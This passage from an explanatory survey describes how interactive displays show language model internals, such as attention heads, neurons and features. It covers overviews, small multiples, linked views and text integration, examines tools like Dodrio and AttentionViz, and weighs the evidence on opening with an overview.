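# Interactive visual interfaces for explaining language model internals: overviews, small multiples, linked views and text integration

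## Language model internals and the principles used to display them

A language model takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each entry in its vocabulary comes next. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of similar steps. Each step produces thousands of intermediate numbers, which are the model's internals. These numbers have no natural appearance, so anyone who wants to look at them must first decide what to draw. Designers of interactive displays have borrowed most of their answers from information visualisation, an older field that studies how to draw abstract data such as statistics, documents and program code.

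### From a prompt to a next token

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. The split differs between models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that teaching displays still use, the vector has 768 entries. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running record at that token's position that every later step reads and adds to.

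Each step in the stack is a layer, and a layer has attention heads and neurons. An attention head moves information between positions. To update the token at position $i$, it computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every position $j$ that it may read, and turns the scores into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 for each updating token. The sum runs only over $k \le i$ because a token can read only itself and earlier tokens. The head then computes a vector $v_j$ from each position it reads, takes the weighted average $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, applies one more fixed transformation, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. A head's contribution therefore depends on both the weights and the vectors. Most displays of attention draw only the weights, even though a position with a large weight contributes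 almost nothing if its vector is close to zero.

A neuron works on one position at a time. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream at that position and applies a fixed function that pushes negative sums towards zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies the activation by a vector specific to that neuron and adds the product to the stream.

After the last layer, a step called "unembedding" converts the residual stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model normalises the scores into probabilities. As Lincroft and colleagues stress, the model does this at every position in the prompt, although a chat window shows only the result from the last one. To produce a second token, the software appends the first to the prompt and runs the model again. The logit lens applies unembedding to intermediate states.

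Heads and neurons are the parts that the designers of the network put there. Features are a different sort of thing. A single neuron is often active on several unrelated kinds of text, which makes it a poor unit to explain, and researchers have therefore looked for directions in the model's internal space that behave more like single concepts. Their usual instrument is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rebuild an activation vector $x$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_k$:

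$$x \approx b + \sum_k f_k d_k$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, and training pushes most of the coefficients $f_k$ to zero on any given token, so only a few directions contribute to the reconstruction. Each direction is a feature, and $f_k$ is its activation. A person or another language model then reads passages on which the feature is active and writes a label such as "legal language". The label is an interpretation. The number of features also depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses, whereas the number of heads in GPT-2 small is fixed.

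### How many numbers one prompt produces

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. In a 20-token prompt, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so each head produces 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 permitted attention weights, and all the heads together produce 30,240. Each neuron also has an activation at every position, which adds 737,280 numbers. These counts exclude the residual stream and the output probabilities.

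The number of activations grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, and the number of attention weights grows roughly with its square. In GPT-2 small, the two totals are equal at 511 tokens, about a page of text, and longer prompts produce more attention weights than activations. GPT-2 small is also tiny by present standards. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads and about 2.3 million neurons, so the same 20-token prompt produces over a million attention weights and about 46 million activations.

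The activations of GPT-2 small fit on an ordinary high-definition monitor, which has about two million pixels, nearly three for each activation. Dense pictures can also be readable. The statistician Edward Tufte's standard example is a map of the galaxies that locates 2,275,328 small rectangles on 61 square inches of paper, in ten shades of grey. Tufte calculates in *Visual Display of Quantitative Information* that this comes to 110,000 numbers per square inch. A reader can see structure in the map because rectangles that are neighbours on paper are neighbours in the sky. The numbering of neurons has no such meaning. Shuffling the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, would not change what the model computes, so a picture of all 36,864 in numerical order looks mostly like static. Tokens and layers do have an order, which is a good reason to use them as the axes of a display.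 For heads and neurons, the designer has to supply some arrangement or summary before a reader can see any structure.

### The four principles and where they come from

Statisticians and interface designers faced a similar problem with complicated data decades ago. McDonald, Stuetzle and Buja (1990), in *Painting multiple views of complex objects*, observed that the common approach of drawing one equally complicated picture seldom works well. They recommended several simple displays, each showing one aspect of the data, but acknowledged that viewers may lose track of how the displays relate. Much of the later practice consists of ways to help viewers keep track of those relationships.

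Overview-first navigation is a way to handle large collections. *The Eyes Have It* (Shneiderman, 1996) gives its standard wording, "overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand." The overview covers the entire collection. Users then zoom in on items of interest, filter out uninteresting ones, and select an item or group to see its values. According to Shneiderman, users can control a detail view by dragging a small box across the overview at magnifications of 3 to 30, but larger magnifications need intermediate views. He adds that filters should redraw the screen in under 100 milliseconds, and that browsing details becomes easy once the user has trimmed the collection to a few dozen items.

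The word "entire" matters because a list of the twenty most active neurons, though useful, has already been filtered, and the viewer cannot tell from it what the other 36,844 were doing. Shneiderman's evidence for the sequence was his own experience. He printed it repeatedly, one line for each project in which he had found himself rediscovering it. He called it only a starting point and added other tasks that a display should support, including keeping a history of users' actions so that they can undo and retrace them. He remarked that most prototypes of the time failed to keep such a history.

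Small multiples help viewers compare data across a series of graphics. Tufte likened them to the frames of a film because each graphic shows the same combination of variables while another variable changes from frame to frame. His first example shows 23 hours of air pollution over Los Angeles in a grid of small maps. Because the maps share a design, viewers focus on changes in the data. In a later book, which UXmatters' *Small Multiples Within a User Interface* (2005) summarises, he added that the charts should fit within a single span of the eye so that viewers can compare them at a glance, without interruption. This condition excludes many software displays, such as rows of charts that the user must scroll through.

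Small multiples have to share a scale as well as a design. *Model Visualization*, Wu's guest lecture for a Stanford course on language technology, defines them as related charts that share the same scale and axes. If colours are scaled to each panel's own largest value, the panels still look alike, but comparing them is misleading because the same colour can represent different values.

Linked views go back to work on scatterplots. A dataset with many variables needs a scatterplot for each pair, and a point in one plot is hard to find in the others. *Brushing Scatterplots* (Becker and Cleveland, 1987) described a rectangle, called the brush, that an analyst moves over one plot with a mouse. The brush can highlight, delete or label the points beneath it, and the effect appears on all the plots simultaneously. McDonald and colleagues trace the idea to the late 1970s. In their own example, they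 displayed a satellite image of the place in Brazil where the muddy Rio Solimões meets the dark Rio Negro, beside a plot of the same pixels by brightness in two spectral bands. When they swept the brush across the confluence on the image, the highlight moved along a straight line in the plot, from muddy water to dark. The pixels in between were therefore simple mixtures of the two. Finding this required both views, because it depended on matching each pixel's location to its brightness in the two bands.

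They also pointed out that a program linking plots must record what each mark stands for, independently of its position in a list. Most programs of the time linked plots by row number, so point 7 in one plot was matched to point 7 in another, which fails when the plots contain different sets of data. The same problem arises whenever a display sets two language model prompts side by side. One extra token near the start of a prompt shifts everything after it, so linking by position joins unrelated words.

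The last principle is to put data where the words are. Tufte (2004), in *Sparkline theory and practice*, named the sparkline and defined it as a small, intense, word-sized graphic that can go anywhere a word or number can, including the middle of a sentence. Tufte (2016), in *Sparklines History by Tufte*, traces similar graphics back to 1324. Goffin, Willett and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the Placement and Design of Word-Scale Visualizations*, widened the class to any graphic that is usually larger than a letter and smaller than a sentence, including heat maps and small geographical maps. They classified placement by drawing one box around the word and another around its graphic. The graphic is in strong context if the boxes touch or overlap, and in weaker context if they do not touch but the word's position still determines the graphic's. A graphic in the margin whose position is unrelated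 to the word is out of context.

Goffin and colleagues describe the drawbacks of different ways to place graphics in text. A graphic set within a line pushes the text apart and can be no taller than the type. A graphic that appears only when the reader points at a word keeps the page clean but makes it harder to compare two words. Permanent graphics allow comparison but may overwhelm the reader. They also cite an experiment in which people judged differences on line charts more slowly and less accurately when the charts were very short.

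In its narrow sense, "text integration" means placing data in, on or directly beside the words it concerns, and this is the sense that matters for reading a model's activity. Most displays of language models do this by shading the words themselves, which is the extreme case of strong context because the word and its graphic occupy the same box. Wu uses the term more broadly, for tying a prose explanation to the picture it describes through layout and consistent colour. The two senses overlap in explanatory articles, where the sentence that mentions a token may have the same colour as the token in the diagram.

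Wu's lecture lists all four principles on one slide and illustrates them with Jay Alammar's display of neuron activity, which sorts neurons into a handful of groups that tend to be active together. The overview shows line charts of all the groups and colours each token by its most active group. The detail view colours the tokens by one chosen group. Wu adds on the next slide that more than five colours are usually overwhelming, as are lines that oscillate, so an overview of 36,864 neurons has to summarise them heavily.

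### One head and five words

Suppose a model processes "The dog chased its tail" and each word is one token. The table gives the attention weights of one head. The values are invented, but they follow the rules that every row sums to 1 and no token attends to a later one.

| Updating token | The | dog | chased | its | tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | | | | |
| dog | 0.60 | 0.40 | | | |
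| chased | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | | |
| its | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.05 | |
| tail | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

For an overview, the designer shrinks the table to a thumbnail, a triangle of 15 shaded squares without numbers, and places it among the thumbnails of the other 143 heads. A user who notices the dark square in the fourth row can zoom in on this head. Hiding every weight below 0.5 leaves five squares, and pointing at one of them brings up the detail that "its" attends to "dog" with a weight of 0.75. One of the five, the weight of 1.00 at the top left, is uninformative because the first token can attend only to itself. That weight is the same in every head and passes any filter.

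Small multiples repeat a chart for each value of a variable, and within one attention head the obvious choice of variable is the token being updated. This gives five bar charts in a row, each with the same five token positions on the horizontal axis and the same vertical scale from 0 to 1. The tallest bar for "its" is 1.5 times as tall as the tallest bar for "tail". If the software scaled each chart to its own maximum, the two bars would be the same height, and readers would think the head was equally concentrated for both words.

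Linked views show the sentence, the triangle and the bar charts on the screen together, and clicking "its" in the sentence outlines the fourth row of the triangle and the fourth chart. This saves the user from counting rows, without computing anything new, and is much more useful with five hundred tokens than with five.

Text integration replaces the triangle with the sentence in ordinary type. When the reader selects "its", a dark patch appears behind "dog" and faint ones appear behind "The", "chased" and "its". The reader doesn't have to learn how to read a matrix, but sees only four weights at a time instead of fifteen, and has to remember one picture while looking at the other to compare "its" with "tail".

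### Who uses the displays, and what "helps" means

Which of these trade-offs is best depends on the user. In *The Role of Interactive Visualization in Explaining (Large) NLP Models*, Brath, Keim and colleagues (2023) sort users by their knowledge of models and of the subject matter. Model builders may want fine-grained views to find bugs, subject experts may need to see which concepts and words a model draws on, and general users may only want to know whether it is biased. This position paper came out of discussions among specialists, so it records what specialists think these users need.

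A slightly different division is more useful for the evidence on displays. Learners want to know how transformers work in general, so almost any prompt and a fairly small model will do. People who use a model's output in their work, such as translators or clinicians, care about the output in front of them and whether to rely on it. They may know their own field thoroughly and have no interest in attention heads. Interpretability researchers want claims about how a model computes something that hold on prompts they have not yet tried. A display can suggest such a claim, but Brath and colleagues point out that visualisation is rarely used to confirm a formal hypothesis quantitatively.

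A chart that suits one group can confuse another before they get to any question about the model. Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students used a standard research display, a heat map of layers against token positions. Ten of the thirteen rated themselves "not at all" or "slightly" familiar with heat maps, and participants had trouble connecting the chart with the residual stream.

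"Helps" also has three meanings. People may prefer a display, they may do some task faster or more accurately with it, or they may come away with more accurate beliefs about how the model works. Writers on the subject move freely between these meanings, but results for one are weak evidence for the others.

People's preferences can vary even when the information stays the same. Wu cites a study by Mucha and colleagues in which the visual form of an explanation had significant effects although the underlying explanation was much the same. Measures of performance can also conflict. In work by Cheng and colleagues, which Wu also cites, an interactive explanation of a decision-making algorithm improved comprehension but took people more time, so whether it helps depends on how much time the user has. A single experiment can also produce mixed results. When Lincroft and colleagues compared their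 PatchLens interface with an established teaching tool on 61 non-experts, the knowledge test was inconclusive, but PatchLens participants reported lower mental demand, and 21 of 32 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group.

A truer account of the model is the hardest of these to measure, because the experimenter must know independently what the model does. Many tasks avoid this problem by asking about the display instead. In the example above, a task might ask which word "its" draws on most. The right answer is "dog", and a good display will raise the score. But the weight of 0.75 doesn't show whether the head's attention to "dog" affects the model's next word, because the vector that the head moves may be negligible or later layers may cancel it. To find out, a researcher has to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes, as in activation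 patching. A person can therefore like a display and read it quickly and correctly, but still be wrong about the model. Reviewing earlier work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most, Lincroft and colleagues report that the maps often look similar whether or not a model has learned anything, and that users treat highlighted regions as causes of the output even when the model does not rely on them.

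## Overviews of all heads, neurons or features, and the way down to detail

Shneiderman's sequence begins with the whole collection, but a language model has too many heads and neurons to show each one in full on a screen. *Overview use in multiple visual information resolution interfaces* (Lam, Munzner and Kincaid, 2007) explains that overviews usually leave out visual detail to fit more in, and that designers assume users can still pick out the regions that deserve a closer look. That assumption fails if the reduction removes whatever makes a head interesting, because users then have no reason to open that head.

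Designers of displays for language models have mostly condensed the full set of components in one of three ways. They give each component a few summary scores, project vectors onto a flat map, or draw every component as a dot or a pixel.

### Summary scores for every head

Dodrio (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021), a tool built for language researchers, summarises the 144 heads of BERT, a 2018 Google model in which tokens can attend to both earlier and later tokens. The overview is a grid of circles, one for each head, and three scores determine how each circle looks.

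The semantic score $m$ compares the attention that each token receives with how much the token matters. Let $a_{ij}$ be the head's attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, so that token $j$ receives $r_j = \sum_i a_{ij}$ in total. Let $t_j$ be the token's sentiment score or, if the dataset has none, its saliency, an estimate of how much it contributes to the model's prediction. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

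$$m = \frac{\sum_j r_j t_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j r_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j t_j^2}}$$

The syntactic score $n$ measures how well a head's attention matches grammatical dependencies. A parser or a human annotator has already linked each word to the word it depends on, such as "The" to "dog". For each type of grammatical relation, Dodrio calculates how often the token a word attends to most is the one it depends on. The head's score is its highest accuracy on any single type.

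The importance score $c$ is the head's largest attention weight on a sentence, averaged over all sentences in the dataset. Users can switch to a measure based on gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each weight.

Dodrio then draws each head as a circle. The hue represents $m - n$, from blue for syntactic heads through purple to red for semantic ones. The darkness represents the larger of $m$ and $n$, so a pale circle is a head that has low scores on both. The size represents $c$.

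The design is compact, and a user can find the dark blue circles in a second or two. But each score can be high for the wrong reason. Suppose that in "The dog chased its tail" again, "dog", "chased" and "tail" each have a saliency of 1 and the other two words 0. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all five words has a semantic score of 0.77, while a head that attends only to "chased", a salient word, scores 0.58.

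The syntactic score has a similar weakness. A head that always attends to the next token links "The" to "dog" and "its" to "tail", and both links are grammatically correct. It would score well on articles and possessives without any sensitivity to grammar. Because Dodrio keeps only each head's best relation, the circle also doesn't show whether the head does well on one type of relation or several.

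The default importance score measures how concentrated a head's attention is, not how much the head affects the output. Many GPT-2 heads give most of their attention to the first token, apparently when no other token is relevant, and such heads would get large circles.

Wang and colleagues found the limits of the score when they loaded DistilBERT, a version of BERT with half the layers. Every head had an importance very close to one, so all the circles were the same size. The circles in later layers were also paler than BERT's. They suggest that DistilBERT may have learned linguistic knowledge that neither score captures, but say this would need a quantitative test. A simpler conclusion is that the heads in later layers score low on the two measures Dodrio computes.

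The user clicks a circle in the overview to see that head's attention weights. Dodrio then draws one sentence as a graph, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as arrows between them. More salient tokens are darker. A threshold control hides weak arrows, and pointing at a word highlights its arrows. The user can arrange the tokens in a compact ring or in a grid that preserves reading order, and can pick another sentence from a table or from a scatterplot of the whole dataset. An expanded version of the overview replaces each circle with a miniature ring showing the head's attention on the current sentence, so the user can inspect the patterns before choosing a head. The model view in BertViz, an earlier tool, also shows a thumbnail of every head for a single sentence.

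Wang and colleagues demonstrate the route from overview to detail with a film review. Its first half praises a film for avoiding the clichés of its genre, and its second half begins with "it". They pick a head with a high semantic score, layer 1 head 7, and point at "it". The strongest arrow goes to "film", the word the pronoun refers to. This example shows clearly how the tool works, but it is weak evidence about the head. BERT has 144 heads, and a user who searches them will probably find one that connects any given pair of words. Showing that this head resolves pronouns would require counting how often it links a pronoun to the right noun over many sentences, including some in which the wrong noun is closer.

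The two levels also cover different data, because the syntactic and importance scores are averages over a dataset and the graph shows one sentence. A head can therefore be correctly marked with a dark blue circle but perform no grammatical function in the sentence that the user opens.

### Queries and keys in one space

Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, wanted an overview that shows patterns across many sentences without deciding in advance what to score. They went back to the vectors from which a head computes its attention weights. For each token, a head multiplies the token's vector by two fixed matrices to produce a query $q_i$, which represents what the token is looking for, and a key $k_j$, which represents what it offers to others. The score that goes into the formula for attention weights is

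$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, 64 in the models they studied. A large dot product means a large attention weight. AttentionViz plots all the queries and keys of a head as points in a single scatterplot, with the aim of putting a query close to the keys that it attends to.

Raw query and key vectors often form two separate clouds. In GPT-2, their lengths can also differ a lot, which produces a tight cluster of queries inside a loose cloud of keys. Yeh and colleagues found two adjustments that fix this without changing any attention weights.

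The first is to add the same vector $v$ to every key. The new score is

$$s'_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot (k_j + v)}{\sqrt{d}} = s_{ij} + b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{q_i \cdot v}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The extra term $b_i$ depends on the query but is the same for every key. When the head turns scores into weights, the term cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij} + b_i}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il} + b_i}} = \frac{e^{b_i}\, e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_i} \sum_l e^{s_{il}}} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}} = a_{ij}$$

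AttentionViz adds the same vector to every key so that the centre of the keys matches the centre of the queries. This doesn't change the attention weights. Suppose a query is (1, 2) and the two keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ignoring the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the scores are 1 and 2, and the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. Adding (3, −1) to both keys raises the scores to 2 and 3, but the weights stay the same because the difference between the scores is still 1. Adding a vector $v$ to the queries instead would add $v \cdot k_j$ to each score, which differs from key to key and doesn't cancel.

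The other adjustment is to multiply every query by a number $c$ and divide every key by it. This leaves the scores themselves unchanged, because

$$(c\,q_i) \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{c}\,k_j\right) = q_i \cdot k_j$$

AttentionViz chooses the $c$ that makes distance and dot product agree most closely, giving extra weight to pairs that are near each other.

Distance still can't match attention perfectly. The squared distance between a query and a key is

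$$\|q_i - k_j\|^2 = \|q_i\|^2 + \|k_j\|^2 - 2\, q_i \cdot k_j$$

For a given query, the nearest key is sure to have the largest dot product only if all keys have the same length. AttentionViz mostly uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors, because ordinary distance agreed less well with the dot products. After both adjustments, the average rank correlation between cosine distance and dot product was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that closer pairs always have larger dot products. Distance therefore approximates the dot product very well for BERT and noticeably less well for GPT-2.

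Two points can also be close without any attention between them. Each plot combines 200 sentences, but the model computes attention only within a sentence. In GPT-2, a query also can't attend to a later token. Closeness therefore means that the head would connect the two tokens if they appeared in the same text in the right order.

### What the flat map distorts

Those correlations describe the 64-dimensional vectors, but the user sees a two- or three-dimensional plot, which loses a lot of information. For example, 65 points can all be equally far apart in 64 dimensions, but at most three can be in a flat plot, so any flat plot of the 65 must show differences in distance that don't exist.

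AttentionViz offers three projection methods, which distort the data in different ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the two directions along which the points vary most and drops the rest. It never draws two points farther apart than they are, so a gap in the plot is real, but points that look close may be far apart along a dropped direction.

t-SNE, which produced many of AttentionViz's most striking pictures, gives up on preserving distances and tries to preserve neighbours. It converts the original distances into a probability $p_{ij}$ that $i$ and $j$ are neighbours, does the same for positions on the screen to get $g_{ij}$, and moves the points around to reduce

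$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{g_{ij}}$$

Separating a pair with a large $p_{ij}$ adds a lot to the sum, but a pair with a $p_{ij}$ near zero adds almost nothing wherever it lands, so t-SNE does little to preserve the distance between two remote clusters. It also adjusts the size of the neighbourhood around each point so that every point has roughly the same number of neighbours. This expands dense clusters and shrinks sparse ones, so the area of a cluster on screen is a poor guide to how spread out it was in the original data. UMAP works from a graph of nearest neighbours and has much the same weaknesses. Both methods can give different layouts when the user changes the settings or the random starting positions.

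In AttentionViz, a tight group of queries and keys is therefore worth investigating, but the distance between two groups, their relative sizes and the empty space around them are mostly by-products of the method. One expert interviewed by Yeh and colleagues raised this doubt about the shapes in the plots. The same caution applies to maps of features, which often use UMAP to lay out the directions from a sparse autoencoder.

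AttentionViz's route down to detail helps with the problem because the last step doesn't use a projection. The opening screen is a grid of 144 scatterplots, with one row per layer. Clicking a scatterplot enlarges it, and the user can then colour the points by token position, search for a word, or draw lines from each token to the two it attends to most. Clicking a point opens the sentence it came from, with lines whose opacity represents the actual attention weights.

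Yeh and colleagues used this route to interpret some spirals in BERT's layer 3. They enlarged head 9 and coloured its points by position, which showed that tokens run from the start of a sentence on the outside of the spiral to the end on the inside. The sentence view then showed each token attending to the next one. The t-SNE plot only hinted at this pattern, and the evidence for it came from the attention weights. The spiral shape itself probably has no meaning. Small clumps elsewhere in the grid also turned out to be heads that attend by position, and most plots in which queries and keys overlap were of heads whose tokens attend to themselves or to other copies of the same word.

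The overview also revealed two unexpected patterns in GPT-2. One was that many heads had queries much shorter than their keys, with an average difference in length of −4.59, compared with 0.41 in BERT. The other was heavy attention to the first token, which was most common in later layers. Users can hide that token and rescale the remaining weights to see what else a head attends to, but a pattern that appears only after rescaling may represent a tiny share of the original attention.

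The method omits the content that a head moves. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that value vectors are an essential part of attention and that they did not know how to show them alongside queries and keys.

### How these designs scale

The overviews in AttentionViz and Dodrio were designed around earlier models with 12 layers of 12 heads. Each AttentionViz scatterplot contains about 10,000 points. If 144 scatterplots fill a high-definition monitor, each gets a square about 120 pixels wide, or only 1.4 pixels per point. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads, so each square would be 20 pixels wide, too small to make out the scatterplot's shape. Dodrio's circles would still work at 20 pixels, because a circle needs only a colour and a size. Overviews that show scores therefore scale to more heads much better than those that show pictures, but their designers must decide in advance what the user can notice.

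Preparation is also slow. AttentionViz needed about three hours on a data-centre GPU for each text dataset, so its users explore preprocessed sentences and can't type in their own.

### Maps that include every component

The remaining option is to draw everything. One image shows the internal state of Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, for a single prompt. Attention matrices run down the left side in 32 rows, one for each layer. On the right, 64 rows alternate between the residual stream and the neurons' activations. The last step before the output is at the bottom. The image's maker produced versions for prompts such as "2+2=" and thought the result was pretty but probably not very useful for interpretability.

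Much of that is due to the reduction. The residual stream in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries at each position and each layer has 11,008 neurons, but the image is only 1,000 pixels wide. The software therefore divides the row into groups and keeps only the largest value in each (max-pooling). Each pixel represents at least four entries of the residual stream or at least eleven neurons.

Keeping the maximum leaves a single very active neuron visible, whereas averaging would dilute it with ten quiet ones. But the pixel doesn't show which neuron was very active, or whether others were too. If the software compares signed values, a large negative value disappears whenever a positive one shares its pixel. The choice of which eleven neurons share a pixel is also arbitrary, because the numbering of neurons is.

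Pooling also makes rows hard to compare. Suppose every number in the residual stream and among the neurons has an independent 5% chance of being high. A pixel that covers four numbers would be bright 19% of the time, and one that covers eleven would be bright 43% of the time. The neuron rows would look more than twice as busy, even though high values are equally common in the residual stream.

A 2026 library of neuron personas takes a more useful approach to a model of similar size, with 442,368 neurons. It shows the effect of changing one neuron at a time, rather than activity on a prompt. The model was asked "Who are you?" twice for each neuron, first with the neuron pushed up and then with it pushed down, and the replies were sorted into categories. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. The overview has one square for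 each layer and one dot for each neuron, coloured by category. Pointing at a dot brings up its label, clicking it opens the neuron's full reply, and clicking a category hides the others. This design closely follows Shneiderman's sequence and covers twelve times as many neurons as GPT-2 small has.

The display works at this scale because its makers reduced each neuron to a category before drawing it. A dot needs only a few pixels, and a high-definition monitor has nearly five pixels per neuron. Unlike a brightness value, a category also has a plain meaning that the user can check by reading the reply. A separate chart shows the share of persona neurons in each layer, which is more reliable than estimating it from the density of same-coloured dots in a square.

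But this map shows answers to only one question. A neuron that is essential for arithmetic or French verbs may have no influence on how the model describes itself, and its dot will then look like that of a neuron that does nothing. Each neuron has two replies, one for each direction of the push, and a dot of one colour can show only one of them or some combination. Readers also can't interpret the 3.9% without knowing how often the unmodified model gives such replies.

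A collection can cover every neuron without giving an overview of them. *Exploring Llama-3-8B MLP Neurons* provides 32 passages for each of the model's 458,752 neurons, over 14 million in all, and a web page for viewing them. Each passage is 64 tokens long and strongly activates the neuron at its middle token. A user who knows a neuron's number can read its passages in a few minutes but can't see the collection as a whole. The passages also come from the top of the neuron's activation range, so they show little of the text that activates it moderately. Automated descriptions are a partial remedy because they make the neurons searchable, and a user who can search may not need an overview. One system described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same number of neurons, for about 4.6 cents each, or roughly $21,000 in total.

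### The dispute over starting with an overview

Showing an overview first is useful because, as Craft and Cairns explain in *Beyond Guidelines*, some patterns are visible only when all the data is in view, and seeing the major features early helps users decide what to exclude. An overview can also show what a collection lacks. For example, it can show that no head in a layer attends to the previous token, which users can't establish by looking at only some of the heads.

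The advice has much less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Craft and Cairns looked up 52 works that cited Shneiderman's paper and found that 34 described new systems. Many of these cited the sequence as a guiding principle without explaining how they had applied it. Some evaluations used his list of tasks as a checklist for judging software, although Shneiderman had described his ideas as descriptive and explanatory rather than prescriptive. Craft and Cairns found no obvious study that validated the sequence. They thought it worked for most designers, but objected that nobody had shown when it works or what to do when it conflicts with other advice.

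Hornbæk and Hertzum (2011), in *The notion of overview in information visualization*, found that researchers used "overview" to mean either a part of the interface, such as a thumbnail map in the corner, or a user's awareness of what a collection contains and how it fits together. They classified 1,391 sentences containing the word, from 60 papers published between 2000 and 2008. It meant the display in 81% of them and the user's awareness in 14%. The papers seldom examined whether the display produced the awareness.

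Dodrio has an overview in the first sense, but we can't tell from its 144 circles alone whether someone who has looked at them has a correct general idea of how BERT's attention works.

Sixteen of the papers compared interfaces with and without an overview, making 23 comparisons in total. The table shows the results for the four most common measures.

| Measure | Comparisons | Overview better | Baseline better | No significant difference | Significance not reported |
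|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task time | 22 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Errors | 17 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Satisfaction | 15 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Preference | 13 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

People like overviews and often work faster with them, but there is almost no evidence that overviews reduce mistakes. In a typical experiment, reported in *Navigation Patterns and Usability of Zoomable User Interfaces* by Hornbæk, Bederson and Plaisant, 32 people solved navigation and browsing tasks on two maps, with and without an overview. The overview made no difference to how many tasks they solved correctly, but 80% preferred having it.

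None of these studies involved language models, and their tasks were very different from interpretability research. Navigation tasks in the reviewed papers took a median of 80 seconds, and only eight of the 23 comparisons measured what people learned or remembered. Hornbæk and Hertzum suspect that such short tasks and simple measures may explain the disappointing results. They may be right, but the benefit for harder tasks would still be unknown.

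Hornbæk and Hertzum also dispute that the overview should come first. They contrast Shneiderman's view with Tufte's, which is that a good graphic shows the overall structure and fine detail together and that adding detail can make things clearer. They argue that people build and rebuild an overview throughout a task, partly by working with details. They also describe an experiment by Burns on process control displays, in which people noticed a fault sooner when the information was spread over four displays but diagnosed it faster and more accurately when it was integrated into one. This suggests why the order might depend on the task. Noticing that a head is odd and working out what it does may likewise call for different screens.

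### Starting from a search or a detail

Other designers have dropped the opening overview. In *Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand*, a paper on large networks, van Ham and Perer argue that many users have "semi-specific information needs" to which the global structure may be irrelevant. Their users start with a search, see the context around what they found, and expand outwards as needed. This also avoids computing an overview, which slow connections or weak machines may be unable to handle. Luciani and colleagues reverse Shneiderman's order, showing details first, then context, and the overview last.

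Once the user has a starting point, the software has to determine how much of the surroundings to draw. Van Ham and Perer use a degree-of-interest function, which they applied to legal documents, according to von Landesberger's *Multi-Entity Graph Guidance* (2017). In the simplest version, an item's score is its general importance minus its distance from the starting point, and the screen shows only the highest-scoring items. An important case three citations away may therefore outrank a trivial one that is only one citation away. *Juniper* (2018), a similar later design, grows a tree from one chosen node and lines up each node with a row in a table of its attributes. The user can expand or filter the tree.

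Applying this to a language model requires a measure of distance between its parts. Layers and token positions give only a crude measure, because two heads in neighbouring layers may be unrelated. Attribution graphs give a better one by estimating how strongly one feature affects another on a particular prompt. A display can start from the predicted token and follow the strongest effects backwards, but the user won't see a feature whose effect is underestimated.

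Someone who already has a prompt is better off starting from it than from an overview. For example, a teacher who wants to know why a model continues "The dog chased its" with "tail" needs to see the prompt with its last position selected, along with the few heads or features that have the largest estimated effect on the word "tail". An overview, such as 144 circles summarising a dataset of film reviews, becomes useful afterwards, for checking whether a head that looks important here does the same thing on other sentences. Dodrio and AttentionViz suit this user poorly because both open with every head and offer only sentences from a preloaded dataset.

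Someone with a concept in mind should begin with a search, for instance by typing "legal language" and reading the passages that activate the matching features. ConceptViz, a 2025 system for exploring features, starts from a concept in this way. A search finds only features that a person or another model has described in similar words, so it will miss a relevant feature with a vague or mistaken label, and nothing on the screen will show that the feature is missing. This is acceptable for a user who only wants an example of a feature for legal language, but one who wants to claim that a model has no such feature, or exactly three, has to examine the whole collection, preferably by running legal and non-legal texts through the model and comparing the activations of every feature.

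The opening overview suits people who don't yet have a question. AttentionViz reports GPT-2 heads with mismatched queries and keys, which nobody had searched for because there was no reason to expect them.

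## Small multiples and shared scales

A grid of summary circles shows which heads have high scores, but not what their attention patterns look like. To compare the patterns, a user needs a small picture of each one, all drawn to the same design. BertViz, an open-source tool from 2019, brought this arrangement to transformers, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still mentions BertViz when explaining how to plot attention for each head and layer.

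### The three views in BertViz

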